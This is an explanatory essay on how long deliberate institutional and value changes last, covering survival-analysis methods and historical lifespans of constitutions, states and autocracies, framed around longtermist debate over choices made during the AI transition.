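# How Long Institutional and Value Changes Last: The Historical Evidence and What It Says About Choices Made During the AI Transition

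## What it means for a change to last, and how its lifetime is measured

Institutional and cultural persistence is the survival of laws, organisations, beliefs and customs beyond the circumstances that produced them. Historians study it case by case, while economists and political scientists look for it in statistics. The subject has recently become of practical use because some writers expect the people who build and govern advanced artificial intelligence to make choices that will last for thousands or even millions of years. Nobody can observe such a span in advance, but we can find out how long earlier deliberate changes lasted, such as constitutions, religions, the abolition of slavery, and trusts meant to last forever.

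The philosopher William MacAskill makes the case for very durable influence in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks it fairly likely that events within present lifetimes will have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, for instance if artificial general intelligence (AGI: AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human) comes to enforce a constitution. On his estimate the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century. Against this stands the wash-out objection, the claim that the effects of present actions fade or become unpredictable over long periods. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, holds that nobody can justifiably believe of any action now available that it will have a non-negligible positive influence more than a billion years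 from now. (Longtermism is roughly the view that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is whatever is best for the long-term future.)

*The scope of longtermism*, by David Thorstad, distinguishes two reasons why an action's long-run effects may add little to its expected value. The first is fading, which happens when large long-run impacts are too improbable to add much. For example, if an action's long-run impact follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives saved, the chance of an impact worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million. As evidence that real actions behave somewhat like this, Thorstad cites the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, the most and least damaged areas showed no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war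 populations by the mid-1950s. The second reason is unpredictability. The Roman sack of Carthage clearly changed the course of Western history, but it is still very hard to say whether for good or ill, and someone weighing it beforehand would have had to treat the possible benefits and harms as largely cancelling out.

Records of how long past changes lasted are direct evidence about whether effects fade, but only weak evidence about how unpredictable they are. Better evidence on unpredictability would come from a record of long-range forecasts, but Thorstad knows of no studies that test forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific domains.

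Writers in this dispute also use very different timescales. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), start the far future at a point such as 100 years after the decision. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, starts it at 1,000 years. Social scientists who study the past work on a much shorter scale. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a blog post about a review of that literature, counts a causal effect as persistent if it operates over a decade or more, though it acknowledges that this cutoff is fairly arbitrary. An effect that lasted 150 years is striking by that standard, but it does not count against Schwitzgebel's claim about the billion-year future.

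### What it is that lasts

Suppose a parliament passes a Sunday Trading Act in 1850, which closes shops on Sundays and sets up an inspectorate to fine any that open. In 1900 the parliament repeals the Act and copies its rule into a new labour code. A later government drops the rule in 1990. By then most families are used to spending Sunday with relatives, and in 2026 most shops still stay shut because they would have too few customers. The inspectorate also still exists. It took on food hygiene in the 1930s and has done only that since 1990.

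In the 1850 example, the text lasted 50 years and the ban lasted 140. The habit has lasted 176 years so far, and so has the inspectorate, though it has had nothing to do with Sundays for the last 36. The example includes a named body or text, its content (the rule or value it carries), and its effects on how people live. Any of these can outlast the others, so a lifespan means little until the reader knows which one it refers to.

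The distinction matters for the dispute about AI because MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the persistence of any individual or regime. Evidence that constitutions don't last long would not refute him if each new one kept the old principles. An organisation could also survive for a thousand years without supporting his claim, if its members now believed the opposite of what its founders did.

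### Lasting, and lasting because of someone

Persistence is how long a feature of society, or the effect of a past event, lasts after it begins. Contingency is the degree to which the feature would have been absent if a particular choice had gone the other way. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines both quantitatively. Persistence is T, the time for which a feature exists given that some event happened. Contingency is ΔT/T, where ΔT is the part of that time that the event added. It is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event and 0 if the event made no difference to how long the feature existed. A third factor, significance, is ΔV/ΔT, the value added per unit of extra time. The product of the three factors is ΔV, the value that the event contributed.

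In their worked example, a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would exist in periods two and three, and with the event it exists in all four. Persistence is therefore 4 and contingency is 1/2. The two extra periods are worth 1 and 8, an average of 9/2. Multiplying persistence, contingency and this average gives 9, which is the total value of the two extra periods.

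Contingency is easy to overlook when a change has lasted a long time. Suppose reformers persuade their country to adopt a new calendar ten years before it would have done so anyway, and the country keeps it for 500 years. The change's persistence is 500 years, but its contingency is 10/500, or 0.02, because only the first ten of those years were due to the reformers. If the country would have adopted the calendar that same year without them, they would have had no lasting influence on it, however long it stayed in use.

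Tarsney reaches a similar point by asking whether the alternative would have lasted too, a condition he calls complement persistence. Securing a legal right makes a lasting difference only if the right is hard to lose and its absence would also have been hard to end. A coup could later end that difference by abolishing the right, and so could a wave of imitation that brought the right to places without it. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

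Suppose the right has a constant chance a per year of disappearing where it exists, and a constant chance b per year of arriving where it does not. The original choice's effect on the probability of having the right then shrinks as exp(−(a + b)t), because losses and late arrivals both reduce it. If a is 0.2 per cent and b is 2 per cent, half of all such rights would survive without interruption for about 350 years, but half of the original choice's effect would be gone in about 32 years.

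Whether an effect lasts is a separate question from whether anyone intended it. Thorstad is willing to consider only a few long-lived effects, and one is that the introduction of the plough shaped fertility norms and the division of labour between men and women. He notes that many such findings are controversial, but if this one is true, the effect has lasted a very long time and no farmer can have intended it. Foresight is different from intention, and Tarsney also separates it from the power to improve the far future. Perhaps nothing people can do would improve it substantially, even if they knew all the consequences, or perhaps some available actions would, but nobody can tell which. Both problems appear in history, where some planned changes collapsed and others lasted but had different effects from those planned.

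An effect can be persistent, contingent, intended and foreseen, yet may still matter little. A note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* describes someone burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. The object will probably still be there in a million years, and only because that person put it there. Sceptics can accept this example, but they doubt that anyone can deliberately and predictably change something important for that long.

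### Hazard rates, survival and half-lives

The hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. Tarsney defines a persistent state as one with a low probability per unit time of giving way to its opposite, which is to say a low hazard rate. The survival function, S(t), is the share of cases that still exist at age t.

The simplest assumption is a hazard h that never changes. In each short stretch of time the group then loses the same fraction of whatever remains, which gives

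S(t) = exp(−ht).

If the hazard is constant at h a year, the mean life is 1/h. The half-life, the age by which half the cases have ended, is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by h, or about 0.69/h. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the mean life is 100 years and the half-life is 69 years. The mean is longer because a few cases last very long. Only 37 per cent of cases reach 100 years.

The same formula converts a risk over a century into a yearly one. A note in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* uses the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will not survive the century to calculate an annual hazard of about 0.0069. Small risks also compound over time. Schwitzgebel calculates that a 2 per cent risk of extinction per century leaves a 13.3 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years.

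Half-life can also mean the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If a war leaves a town 20 per cent smaller than it would have been, and the gap is 10 per cent after 15 years, the effect has a half-life of 15 years, even though nothing ended on a particular day. An effect may not shrink steadily, or at all. Jaime Sevilla's *Persistence a critical review*, a survey of statistical work on long-run effects, treats it as an open question whether they usually stay constant, shrink or grow over time.

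Hazards need not be constant either. In things that wear out, like human bodies, the hazard rises with age, so older cases can be expected to end sooner. The hazard can also fall with age, since an institution may become safer as it collects money, allies and habits of obedience. But the average hazard of a group can fall even when no member becomes safer, because the frail members go first, and an observer could easily mistake this for entrenchment. Suppose half the institutions in a group face a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year and the other half a constant 0.5 per cent. The average starts at 2.75 per cent. After 50 years most of the frail half has gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.9 per cent.

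### Ten hospitals

Lifespans are hard to measure in practice, mainly because some cases have not ended yet and others have been forgotten. The table lists ten hypothetical charitable hospitals as of 2026.

| Hospital | Founded | Closed | Years observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1900 | 1905 | 5 |
| B | 1950 | 1960 | 10 |
| C | 1920 | 1935 | 15 |
| D | 1980 | 2000 | 20 |
| E | 1996 | still open | 30 |
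| F | 1910 | 1950 | 40 |
| G | 1966 | still open | 60 |
| H | 1946 | still open | 80 |
| I | 1900 | 2010 | 110 |
| J | 1896 | still open | 130 |

Four of the ten hospitals are still open, so their final lifespans are unknown and can only be longer than the table shows. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The six hospitals that closed lasted 200 years in total, an average of 33, which is too low an estimate because it leaves out the four that are doing best. Averaging all ten ages gives 50 years, which is still too low because it treats the four open hospitals as if they all closed today.

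A better estimate uses every year of observation but counts only real closures. The ten hospitals have been open for 500 years in total and six have closed, so the hazard is 6/500, or 1.2 per cent a year. If that hazard is constant, the mean life is 83 years and the half-life is 58. With only six closures, a standard 95 per cent interval for the mean is wide, running from about 38 to 227 years.

The assumption of a constant hazard is doubtful here. In their first 20 years the hospitals accumulated 170 years of operation between them and four closures, a hazard of 2.4 per cent a year. After that came 330 years of operation and two closures, or 0.6 per cent a year. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids the assumption by building the survival function step by step, multiplying at each closure by the share of hospitals still under observation that stayed open. The first four closures bring the surviving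 share down to 0.6. E drops out of observation at age 30, so F is one of five hospitals remaining when it closes at age 40, and the share falls to 0.6 × 4/5, or 0.48. The estimated half-life is therefore 40 years.

If the records of A, B, C and D were lost, as the records of short-lived ventures often are, a historian would find six hospitals with a combined 450 years of operation and two closures, and would calculate a mean life of 225 years by the same method. This error is survivorship bias, which means judging durability only from the cases that lasted long enough to be remembered. No formula can correct it, because the data contain nothing about the missing hospitals. The remedy is a list of cases compiled without regard to how they turned out, such as a register of every hospital at its founding.

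### Which past cases to count

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class. Anyone estimating how long a new hospital will last has to choose a reference class, and that choice can determine the answer.

Suppose instead that the records are complete, but A, B, C and D were the only hospitals without an endowment. The founder of an endowed hospital could then reasonably exclude those four and expect it to last about 225 years, even though that estimate was a mistake in the earlier case. For a hospital without an endowment, the mean is 12.5 years. The narrower class is legitimate because the founder knows on the first day whether there is an endowment. A class defined after seeing which hospitals closed will always seem to predict well. Narrow classes also tend to contain few cases, and two closures are weak evidence for a claim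 about centuries.

Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether rules and values fixed during the development of AGI belong in the same class as earlier attempts to bind the future. If they do, past hazard rates apply to them. In a piece published by Forethought, MacAskill replies that constant change so far does not imply that change will continue, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins but the ball still settles in a slot. He gives reasons for expecting society to settle too, chiefly that new technology could remove two limits on rulers, who until now have died and been unable to fix the values of their successors.

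The image shows only that such a thing is possible. A claim that the old base rate doesn't apply to a new institution is much stronger if the institution avoids the causes that ended most of its predecessors. We can check this, at least where someone has listed the cases from the start, including the failures.

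## National constitutions since 1789

National constitutions suit this kind of count well because people write them deliberately, each one has a date, and the drafters usually hope that their work will last. The political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg searched for every new constitution, amendment and suspension in every independent state since 1789, so their list includes the constitutions that failed. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007) reports their findings up to 2006.

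*The Endurance of National Constitutions* counts a document as a constitution if it meets any one of three conditions: it is titled a constitution, fundamental law or basic law; it contains provisions that make it the country's highest law; or it creates or suspends an executive or a legislature. About nine in ten of the documents counted qualify by their title. Under this definition, Saudi Arabia's constitution is a set of three royal decrees from 1992. The book leaves out the United Kingdom, where much of the constitution is unwritten practice.

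A constitution ends when another replaces it or a government formally suspends it. Heavy revisions are harder to classify. Elkins and colleagues call a change of any size an amendment if the reformers followed the existing constitution's amending procedure, and a replacement if they didn't. By this rule, the American constitution of 1789 replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the framers ignored the amending procedure in the Articles. South Korea's governments have several times used the amending procedure to rewrite the whole constitution, and the rule counts each rewrite as an amendment.

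Of the 792 constitutional systems on the 2007 list, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. Nearly a quarter of the cases are therefore right-censored, meaning that their full lifespans were not yet known. The list also omits a few constitutions that began and ended within one calendar year, so it very slightly overstates how long constitutions last.

### How long they last

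Published figures for a constitution's typical lifespan range from 8 to 19 years, mostly because they measure different things. An early draft of the paper by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) covered 736 constitutions, with a median lifespan of 8 years and a mean of 14.9. Ginsburg gave the Illinois News Bureau a mean of 16 years when the list had grown to about 760, and the mean in the 2007 paper was 17.

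The 2007 paper also contains a survival curve, which allows for the constitutions still in force. On that curve, half of all constitutions have ended by age 18, and 19 per cent reach 50. With so many lasting that long, the mean would be well above the published 17 years, so the published figure is probably close to a raw average, with the same fault as the raw averages for the ten hospitals. The median of 8 is too low for the same reason.

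The figure of 19 years comes from a later book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), which gives it in the *Conclusion* as the predicted life expectancy of a constitution. The publisher's description of the book states that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but the same description on the website of the University of Illinois's Cline Center has nineteen. "Nine" looks like a misprint, although it is close to the raw median.

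The method from the hospital example provides a check. The main regression in the 2007 paper covers 571 deaths of constitutions in 12,454 country-years, a hazard of 4.6 per cent a year. If that hazard were constant, the half-life would be 15 years and the mean life 22. The evidence can't narrow the half-life much further than 15 to 19 years.

The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844 and Haiti 24, so the island of Hispaniola accounts for 7 per cent of the world's total. Removing both countries, which have had roughly 360 years of independence between them, would raise the global mean lifespan of 17 years by less than a year. A reader of the book had complained in *Book Review* (2009) that these two outliers could pull down the average. Differences between regions matter more, with means of 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa.

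Nineteen years is also the term Thomas Jefferson proposed. He calculated from European life expectancies that most of the adults alive at any given moment would be dead after that long. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that every constitution, and most other laws, should expire after that time so that the dead would not rule the living. Madison replied that people who live under an inherited law without objecting can be taken to accept it, that a fixed expiry date would make property rights uncertain, and that a government renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Constitutions have typically lasted about as long as Jefferson proposed, although countries did not adopt his rule. Elkins and colleagues mostly side with Madison, and point out that France is one of the few countries to have remained a stable democracy while repeatedly replacing its constitution.

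### Risk at different ages

If Madison was right about respect, the hazard should fall as a constitution gets older. Estimates of how it changes with age have differed with each version of the data. The 2006 draft had one peak in the early forties and another at about 140 years. By 2007 the peaks had moved to about ages ten and thirty-five, and constitutions did not seem to settle until almost fifty. Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, quoted the book's estimate, in which the hazard peaks once, at age fifteen, with 27 deaths a year per 1,000 constitutions, and falls to 20 by age fifty. He compared this with divorce among Norwegian couples, which peaks after six years of marriage.

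The peaks move too much to be worth explaining. The level of the book's curve is also doubtful. If the annual hazard never rose above 2.7 per cent, about 60 per cent of constitutions would survive for nineteen years, but a half-life of nineteen years means that only half do, which requires an average hazard of 3.6 per cent.

There is better evidence that old constitutions are less likely to end in a given year than young ones. A constant hazard of 4.6 per cent a year would leave 10 per cent of constitutions in force after fifty years, about half the share on the 2007 survival curve, and 1 per cent after 100. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of 900 national constitutions have reached 100, but most of the 900 are too recent to have had the chance. A quarter of the constitutional events in the 2006 draft date from before 1923. If new constitutions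 followed the same pattern, roughly 200 of the 900 were old enough to have reached 100, and about 7 per cent of those did.

This doesn't show that constitutions become entrenched. Western European constitutions last longer on average than Latin American ones, so the weaker constitutions may have been replaced first. Very old constitutions can still be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years. Even at the book's rate of 2 per cent a year, half of all fifty-year-old constitutions would be gone in another 35 years.

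Constitutions have also become less durable. Those adopted up to the First World War lasted 21 years on average, and later ones lasted 12. Part of the difference comes from new states in more turbulent regions, but after Elkins and colleagues controlled for such conditions, constitutions adopted since 1945 still had a 72 per cent higher risk of ending in any given year than those adopted before 1919.

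### What ends them

When a constitution ends, Elkins and colleagues trace it in most cases to a decision by the head of the government. A president or monarch wants to do something the constitution forbids, often because a war or crisis has made its limits more of a burden. If citizens and other officials are likely to resist together, the ruler may back down. A written text helps them resist because everyone can see what counts as a breach, which makes it easier for each of them to expect support from the rest. A ruler who goes ahead can either change the constitution from within, by amendment or a friendly court ruling, or discard it.

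Presidents have responded to term limits by replacing the constitution, having it amended, or obeying it. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. When their legislatures would not amend the term limit, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela replaced the whole constitution. In the same period, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them stand again, and their constitutions survived. Mexico's presidents have kept to the single term set by the constitution of 1917.

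The table gives the main estimates from the 2007 paper. A hazard ratio of 2 means that a constitution's yearly risk of ending is twice that of an otherwise similar one, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is half.

| Event or feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| Each point of movement towards autocracy on a 21-point scale | 1.09 |
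| Each point of movement towards democracy | 1.02 (could be chance) |
| Change of leader | 0.83 (weak evidence) |
| A court with power to review laws against the constitution | 0.57 |
| Longest text compared with shortest | 0.26 |
| Easiest amendment compared with hardest | 0.05 |

Coups more than double the risk that a constitution will be replaced. A change of leader seems, if anything, to be associated with a lower risk, though Elkins and colleagues had expected a higher one. Their account of the causes may explain this result, because a leader who hands over power on time has not needed to get rid of the constitution's rules.

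Regime change and constitutional change overlap only in part. About half of all replacement constitutions come into force within three years of a move towards democracy or autocracy. The Dominican Republic adopted its 29 constitutions under consistently authoritarian governments, while Colombia has gone through several regime changes under one constitution. More than half of the world's constitutions survive shocks such as wars and coups.

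### Whether good design makes a constitution last

For drafters who want a constitution to last, the book recommends flexible amendment, an inclusive process of drafting and adoption, and plenty of detail. Flexibility has the largest estimated effect. To measure it, Elkins and colleagues estimated how likely an amendment would be in a given year under each constitution's procedure, with other conditions held at their average. A constitution one standard deviation above the mean on this measure has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for a constitution one standard deviation below.

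The effect of inclusive adoption depends on the political system. In the least democratic states, where a referendum may be only for show, adoption by referendum or elected convention is associated with a 41 per cent higher hazard of the constitution ending. The same estimates imply a hazard about 80 per cent lower in the most democratic states. The chapter *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* compares the effects of constitutional design as a whole with those of motorcycle helmets, which reduce deaths among riders by 39 per cent, and calls the effects of design almost as dramatic.

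These associations may not be entirely causal, because countries don't adopt amendment rules at random. A country whose parties trust one another can safely adopt an easy procedure, and the same trust might have preserved its constitution under a strict one. Elkins and colleagues control for wealth, ethnic division, democracy and the age of the state, but they have no measure of trust. Other long-standing influences may also be missing, so Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) added geography and historical legacies to the model in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of causal inference, and included case studies in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* partly to address it.

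The results also changed between versions. In the 2006 draft, public ratification had no detectable effect, and a mechanism for constitutional review almost tripled the hazard. In the 2007 paper, which used more data and better measures, review nearly halved it. That paper also predicted that long constitutions would die sooner, because they constrain rulers in more ways. The data suggested the opposite, and by 2009 detail was one of the three features that, according to the theory, help constitutions last. Because detail was added to the theory after this result, the result gives the theory little support. Flexibility was beneficial in both versions, though the earlier one measured it by how often countries actually amended their constitutions.

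Even that result partly depends on how a constitution's death is defined. Suppose two countries make the same sweeping change to their government, but one can do it through an easy amending procedure while the other has to adopt a new constitution. Only the second country's old constitution is counted as dead. In such cases, flexibility would lengthen recorded lifespans even if it preserved nothing of what the founders wanted.

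### The United States and Norway

The American constitution is the oldest national constitution in force, but it has none of the three recommended features. A small group of property owners drafted it, it is short, and amending it requires two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked and lived to 122. Its survival does not refute the statistical tendency for constitutions with these features to last longer, just as Calment's long life does not show that smoking is safe.

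The American constitution has adapted, mainly through the courts. The Supreme Court has read the Commerce Clause broadly enough to let the federal government legislate on civil rights and pollution. This fits the idea that constitutions survive by adapting. But if judges can supply the flexibility that the text lacks, making amendment difficult does not necessarily shorten a constitution's life.

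Norway's constitution of 1814 fits the theory better. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, studied what it could teach countries in transition, and they consider the ease of changing it its greatest strength, as The Local reported. They wrote for its bicentenary, under a programme that Norway's foreign ministry funded. Norwegians amend it regularly, and in 2014 they added a bill of rights, as Kierulf (2017) describes in *Developments in Norwegian Constitutional Law*. On detail, however, Norway is another exception, because its text is relatively brief, according to the Norwegian Courts' *The Norwegian Constitution 200 years and still alive* (2014), which means that the two most famous survivors are both short.

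The American, Norwegian and Dutch constitutions have also lasted in different senses, which a count of lifespans doesn't show. Much of the original American wording is still in force, along with two centuries of interpretation. Norway has kept the same document but changed its contents, and so has the Netherlands with its constitution of 1815. In *The Netherlands Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) attribute the Dutch constitution's endurance to gradual change.

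### What a replacement carries over

Elkins and colleagues coded constitutions on 92 attributes and compared each text with the one before it. Constitutions correlate at 0.98 with their own earlier versions after a year of amendments, while new constitutions correlate at 0.53 with the ones they replace. This difference supports treating replacement as the death of a constitution, although much of the old content seems to carry over.

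The 0.53 correlation between a constitution and its predecessor does not show how much the new one inherited. Almost any two constitutions share some provisions, such as a legislature and a head of state, so even unrelated ones would correlate to some degree, and that degree is unknown. The correlation also covers only the texts, which can differ from practice. Mexico's 1917 constitution did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s.

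Amendments can change a constitution as much as replacing it would, but usually only over a very long time. If each year with an amendment multiplied a constitution's similarity to the original by 0.98, about thirty such years would reduce it to 0.53. The 2007 data contain roughly one amendment for every seven years a constitution is in force, so at the average pace this would take about two centuries. Few constitutions last that long, so most lose more of their original content through replacement than through amendment.

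A constitution counts as surviving even if a single amendment removes its most important provision. Version 6.0 of the constitutional data, which Elkins and Ginsburg released in 2026, covers events through 2025. It adds 74 amendments but only four new constitutions, those of Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea, according to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*. ConstitutionNet's review of 2025, *A Year in Constitution-Building*, attributes the overwhelming majority of that year's amendments to anti-democratic actors, who used them to strengthen the executive, undermine the rule of law or encroach on human rights.

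Drafters can use the half-life of 15 to 19 years to estimate how long their constitution will stay in force, but not how long its principles will last. Chile's 1980 constitution, for example, first served Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship and then, after heavy amendment, a democracy.

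## Premodern states and modern autocracies

States usually outlive their constitutions, as Chile and France have done, so the short half-life of constitutions is a poor guide to how long a state will last. States are also harder to count, because few have an agreed founding date and many ended over several decades. In the largest study so far, *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. They found that the risk of a state ending rises steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then stays roughly level.

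Nearly all premodern states have ended, so right-censoring hardly affects this result. The difficulty is in deciding what to count.

### What counts as a state, and as its end

The study's main list of states is *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), which defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. Kemp drew on older surveys of empires, an encyclopedia, a database of modern wars, and Seshat, a large databank of historical information. To qualify, a state needed a formal apparatus for imposing rules, authority that did not depend on the ruler's charisma, and control over more than one city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed that it was a state. The full list has more than 440 entries and runs to 2021. The study used 324 of them.

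The dates are the ones historians commonly accept and aren't based on a numerical threshold. One could date the end of the Byzantine Empire to 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Ottomans, to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up the empire's territory, or to the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its land to the Islamic caliphates. Kemp explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that he and his colleagues handled such disputes by using both early and late estimates for each state's beginning and end.

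Kemp's list includes endings that were not collapses, such as Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another after a coup. CSER, a University of Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, so Rome's change would not count.

Kemp's later book gives an average lifespan of 326 years for all states, according to Open Forum's *Goliath's curse*. At the extremes, China's Later Han lasted four years, the Ghana Empire 900, and Byzantium about a thousand. Kemp's average for empires larger than a million square kilometres is shorter, at 155 years, NZCity reports.

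Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, gets similar figures from a separate list of 168 empires, with a mean duration of 298 years and a median of 210. The longest-lived are the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in Iran, at around 2,000 years each, followed by the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice, at just over 1,000. MOROS leaves out Elam and Venice, along with 28 other polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain.

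Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending stops rising at 200 years, and many states lasted well past that age. Some summaries, including Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), instead give 200 years as the typical lifespan. An average of 201 years comes from a different database, which covers historical crises.

### Whether the risk rises with age

An earlier study, Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), concluded that an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age. The lifespans of 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 fitted the curve for a constant risk, with a mean of about 220 years and a half-life of about 150. According to Isegoria's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Arbesman granted that more complicated equations would describe the lifespans more precisely.

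With only 41 cases, he could easily have missed a lower risk of ending among young empires. At his constant hazard, about eight of the 41 should end within fifty years. If the hazard in those years were actually half as high, about four should, but chance alone often moves a count of eight by two or three. With 324 states, the expected numbers are 66 and 35, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

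Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because Ciliberti had 168 empires and also found a constant hazard. His test was lenient, though. It measures the largest gap between the observed and theoretical survival curves, and with 168 cases a gap of less than about 10 percentage points is not significant. Halving the hazard for the first fifty years would produce a gap of only about 7 points. Ciliberti acknowledges that passing the test doesn't prove the hazard is constant.

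Definitions may matter as much. Arbesman and Ciliberti studied empires, which Ciliberti defines as one polity ruling over others, while Scheffer and colleagues also included ordinary states. A kingdom that conquers its neighbours after a century of independence may be counted as a new empire, even though its safest years have already passed. Ciliberti's data give this explanation some support. Measured by the number of modern countries it covered, the average empire was already about two-thirds of its maximum size in its first recorded years.

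The rise in risk could also be partly an artefact of which states are on the list. A warlord's realm that fell apart at his death would probably fail Kemp's requirement that authority not depend on charisma, and it might have left no records. Leaving out such cases would make young states look safer than they were, which is another form of survivorship bias. Some very brief states are on the list, but nobody knows how many are missing.

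Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded dynasties, which tend to be short-lived, and when they analysed 291 polities from Seshat. The Seshat result is not fully independent evidence because Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS.

If states do age, the likely reasons include environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. The study did not test which of these matters. Kemp points to evidence from two societies that were not states, the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. Shortly before their collapses, both populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts. This is consistent with declining resilience but doesn't identify a cause either.

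Arbesman finds that age never affects a state's risk, while Scheffer and colleagues find that ageing has no visible effect after two centuries. On either account, a state aged 800 faces about the same risk as one aged 200. Neither finds that older states are safer, as older constitutions are. Both findings describe averages, though, and as with constitutions, the early loss of the weakest states could hide changes in those that remain.

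According to *The vulnerability of aging states*, some states lasted for millennia because their risk of ending levelled off. A human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives much past 100, but a constant risk leaves a few very old survivors. At Arbesman's rate, about one empire in a hundred would reach its thousandth year. At Ciliberti's, about six of his 168 would, and at least five did. However, two of them, Elam and the Pandyas, lasted around 2,000 years, and a constant risk predicts only about 0.2 such cases. Either these two were unusually sturdy, or historians have grouped several states under one name. Elam had several dynasties, and neighbours ruled the Pandyas for long periods.

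### Autocracies since 1946

Modern political scientists usually measure regimes, a narrower unit than states. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as the basic rules, formal or informal, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. Iran has been autocratic since 1925, but they count two regimes there, the monarchy that fell in 1979 and the rule of the clerics since. They recorded the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people.

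The median regime lasted 14 years. On average, individual dictators lasted about half as long as regimes. Unbroken periods of dictatorship, which may contain several regimes, had a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy. Part of this ordering follows from the definitions, because a period of dictatorship can't be shorter than any regime within it. The 14 years can't be compared directly with the 210 years for empires, because one state may have many regimes.

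| Regime type | Who controls policy | Typical duration | Endings that involved force | More common successor, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | The officer corps | 8 years | Under half | Democracy |
| Personalist | One dominant leader | 8 years | Over 80% | Another autocracy |
| Dominant-party | A ruling party | About 23 years | Over 60% | Another autocracy |
| Monarchy | A royal family | About 23 years | Over half | Another autocracy |

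The 8-year figure is the median for military and personalist regimes combined. The 23-year figure is approximate because Geddes and colleagues report only that party regimes and monarchies last about as long as unbroken periods of dictatorship.

The figure for monarchies is probably too low, because many were still in power when the data ended. About 2 per cent of monarchies fell in any given year, compared with 13 per cent of military regimes. At a constant rate of 2 per cent a year, monarchies would have a half-life of about 35 years. The blog Abandoned Footnotes found a similar half-life, nearly 32 years, using data on hereditary monarchies that include nineteenth-century cases such as tsarist Russia.

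What happens to rulers after they lose power helps explain why different types of autocracy end differently. Of personalist leaders who lost office, 69 per cent were exiled, jailed or killed, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in party regimes. A leader who expects prison has little reason to negotiate, and personalist regimes rarely leave behind a party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity. Officers can more easily return to their barracks, and military regimes were the only type that usually gave way to democracy.

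Fewer than one in five of the regimes removed by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that lost an election or changed their own rules. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between the countries, so the use of force may not explain the gap. Democratisation became more common for every type of regime after 1990.

The dataset behind these figures was last updated in June 2014, according to its QoG catalogue entry, *Autocratic Regime Data*. It therefore omits later regime endings, including that of the Syrian regime, which was fighting a civil war when Geddes and colleagues published and fell in December 2024.

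### Ambition and lifespan

In a proclamation to the 1934 Nazi party rally, Hitler promised that Germany would have no other revolution for a thousand years. His regime lasted twelve years, from 1933 to 1945. That is close to the median for later autocracies and slightly longer than a typical military or personalist regime, so the base rate would have given a good estimate of how long it would last.

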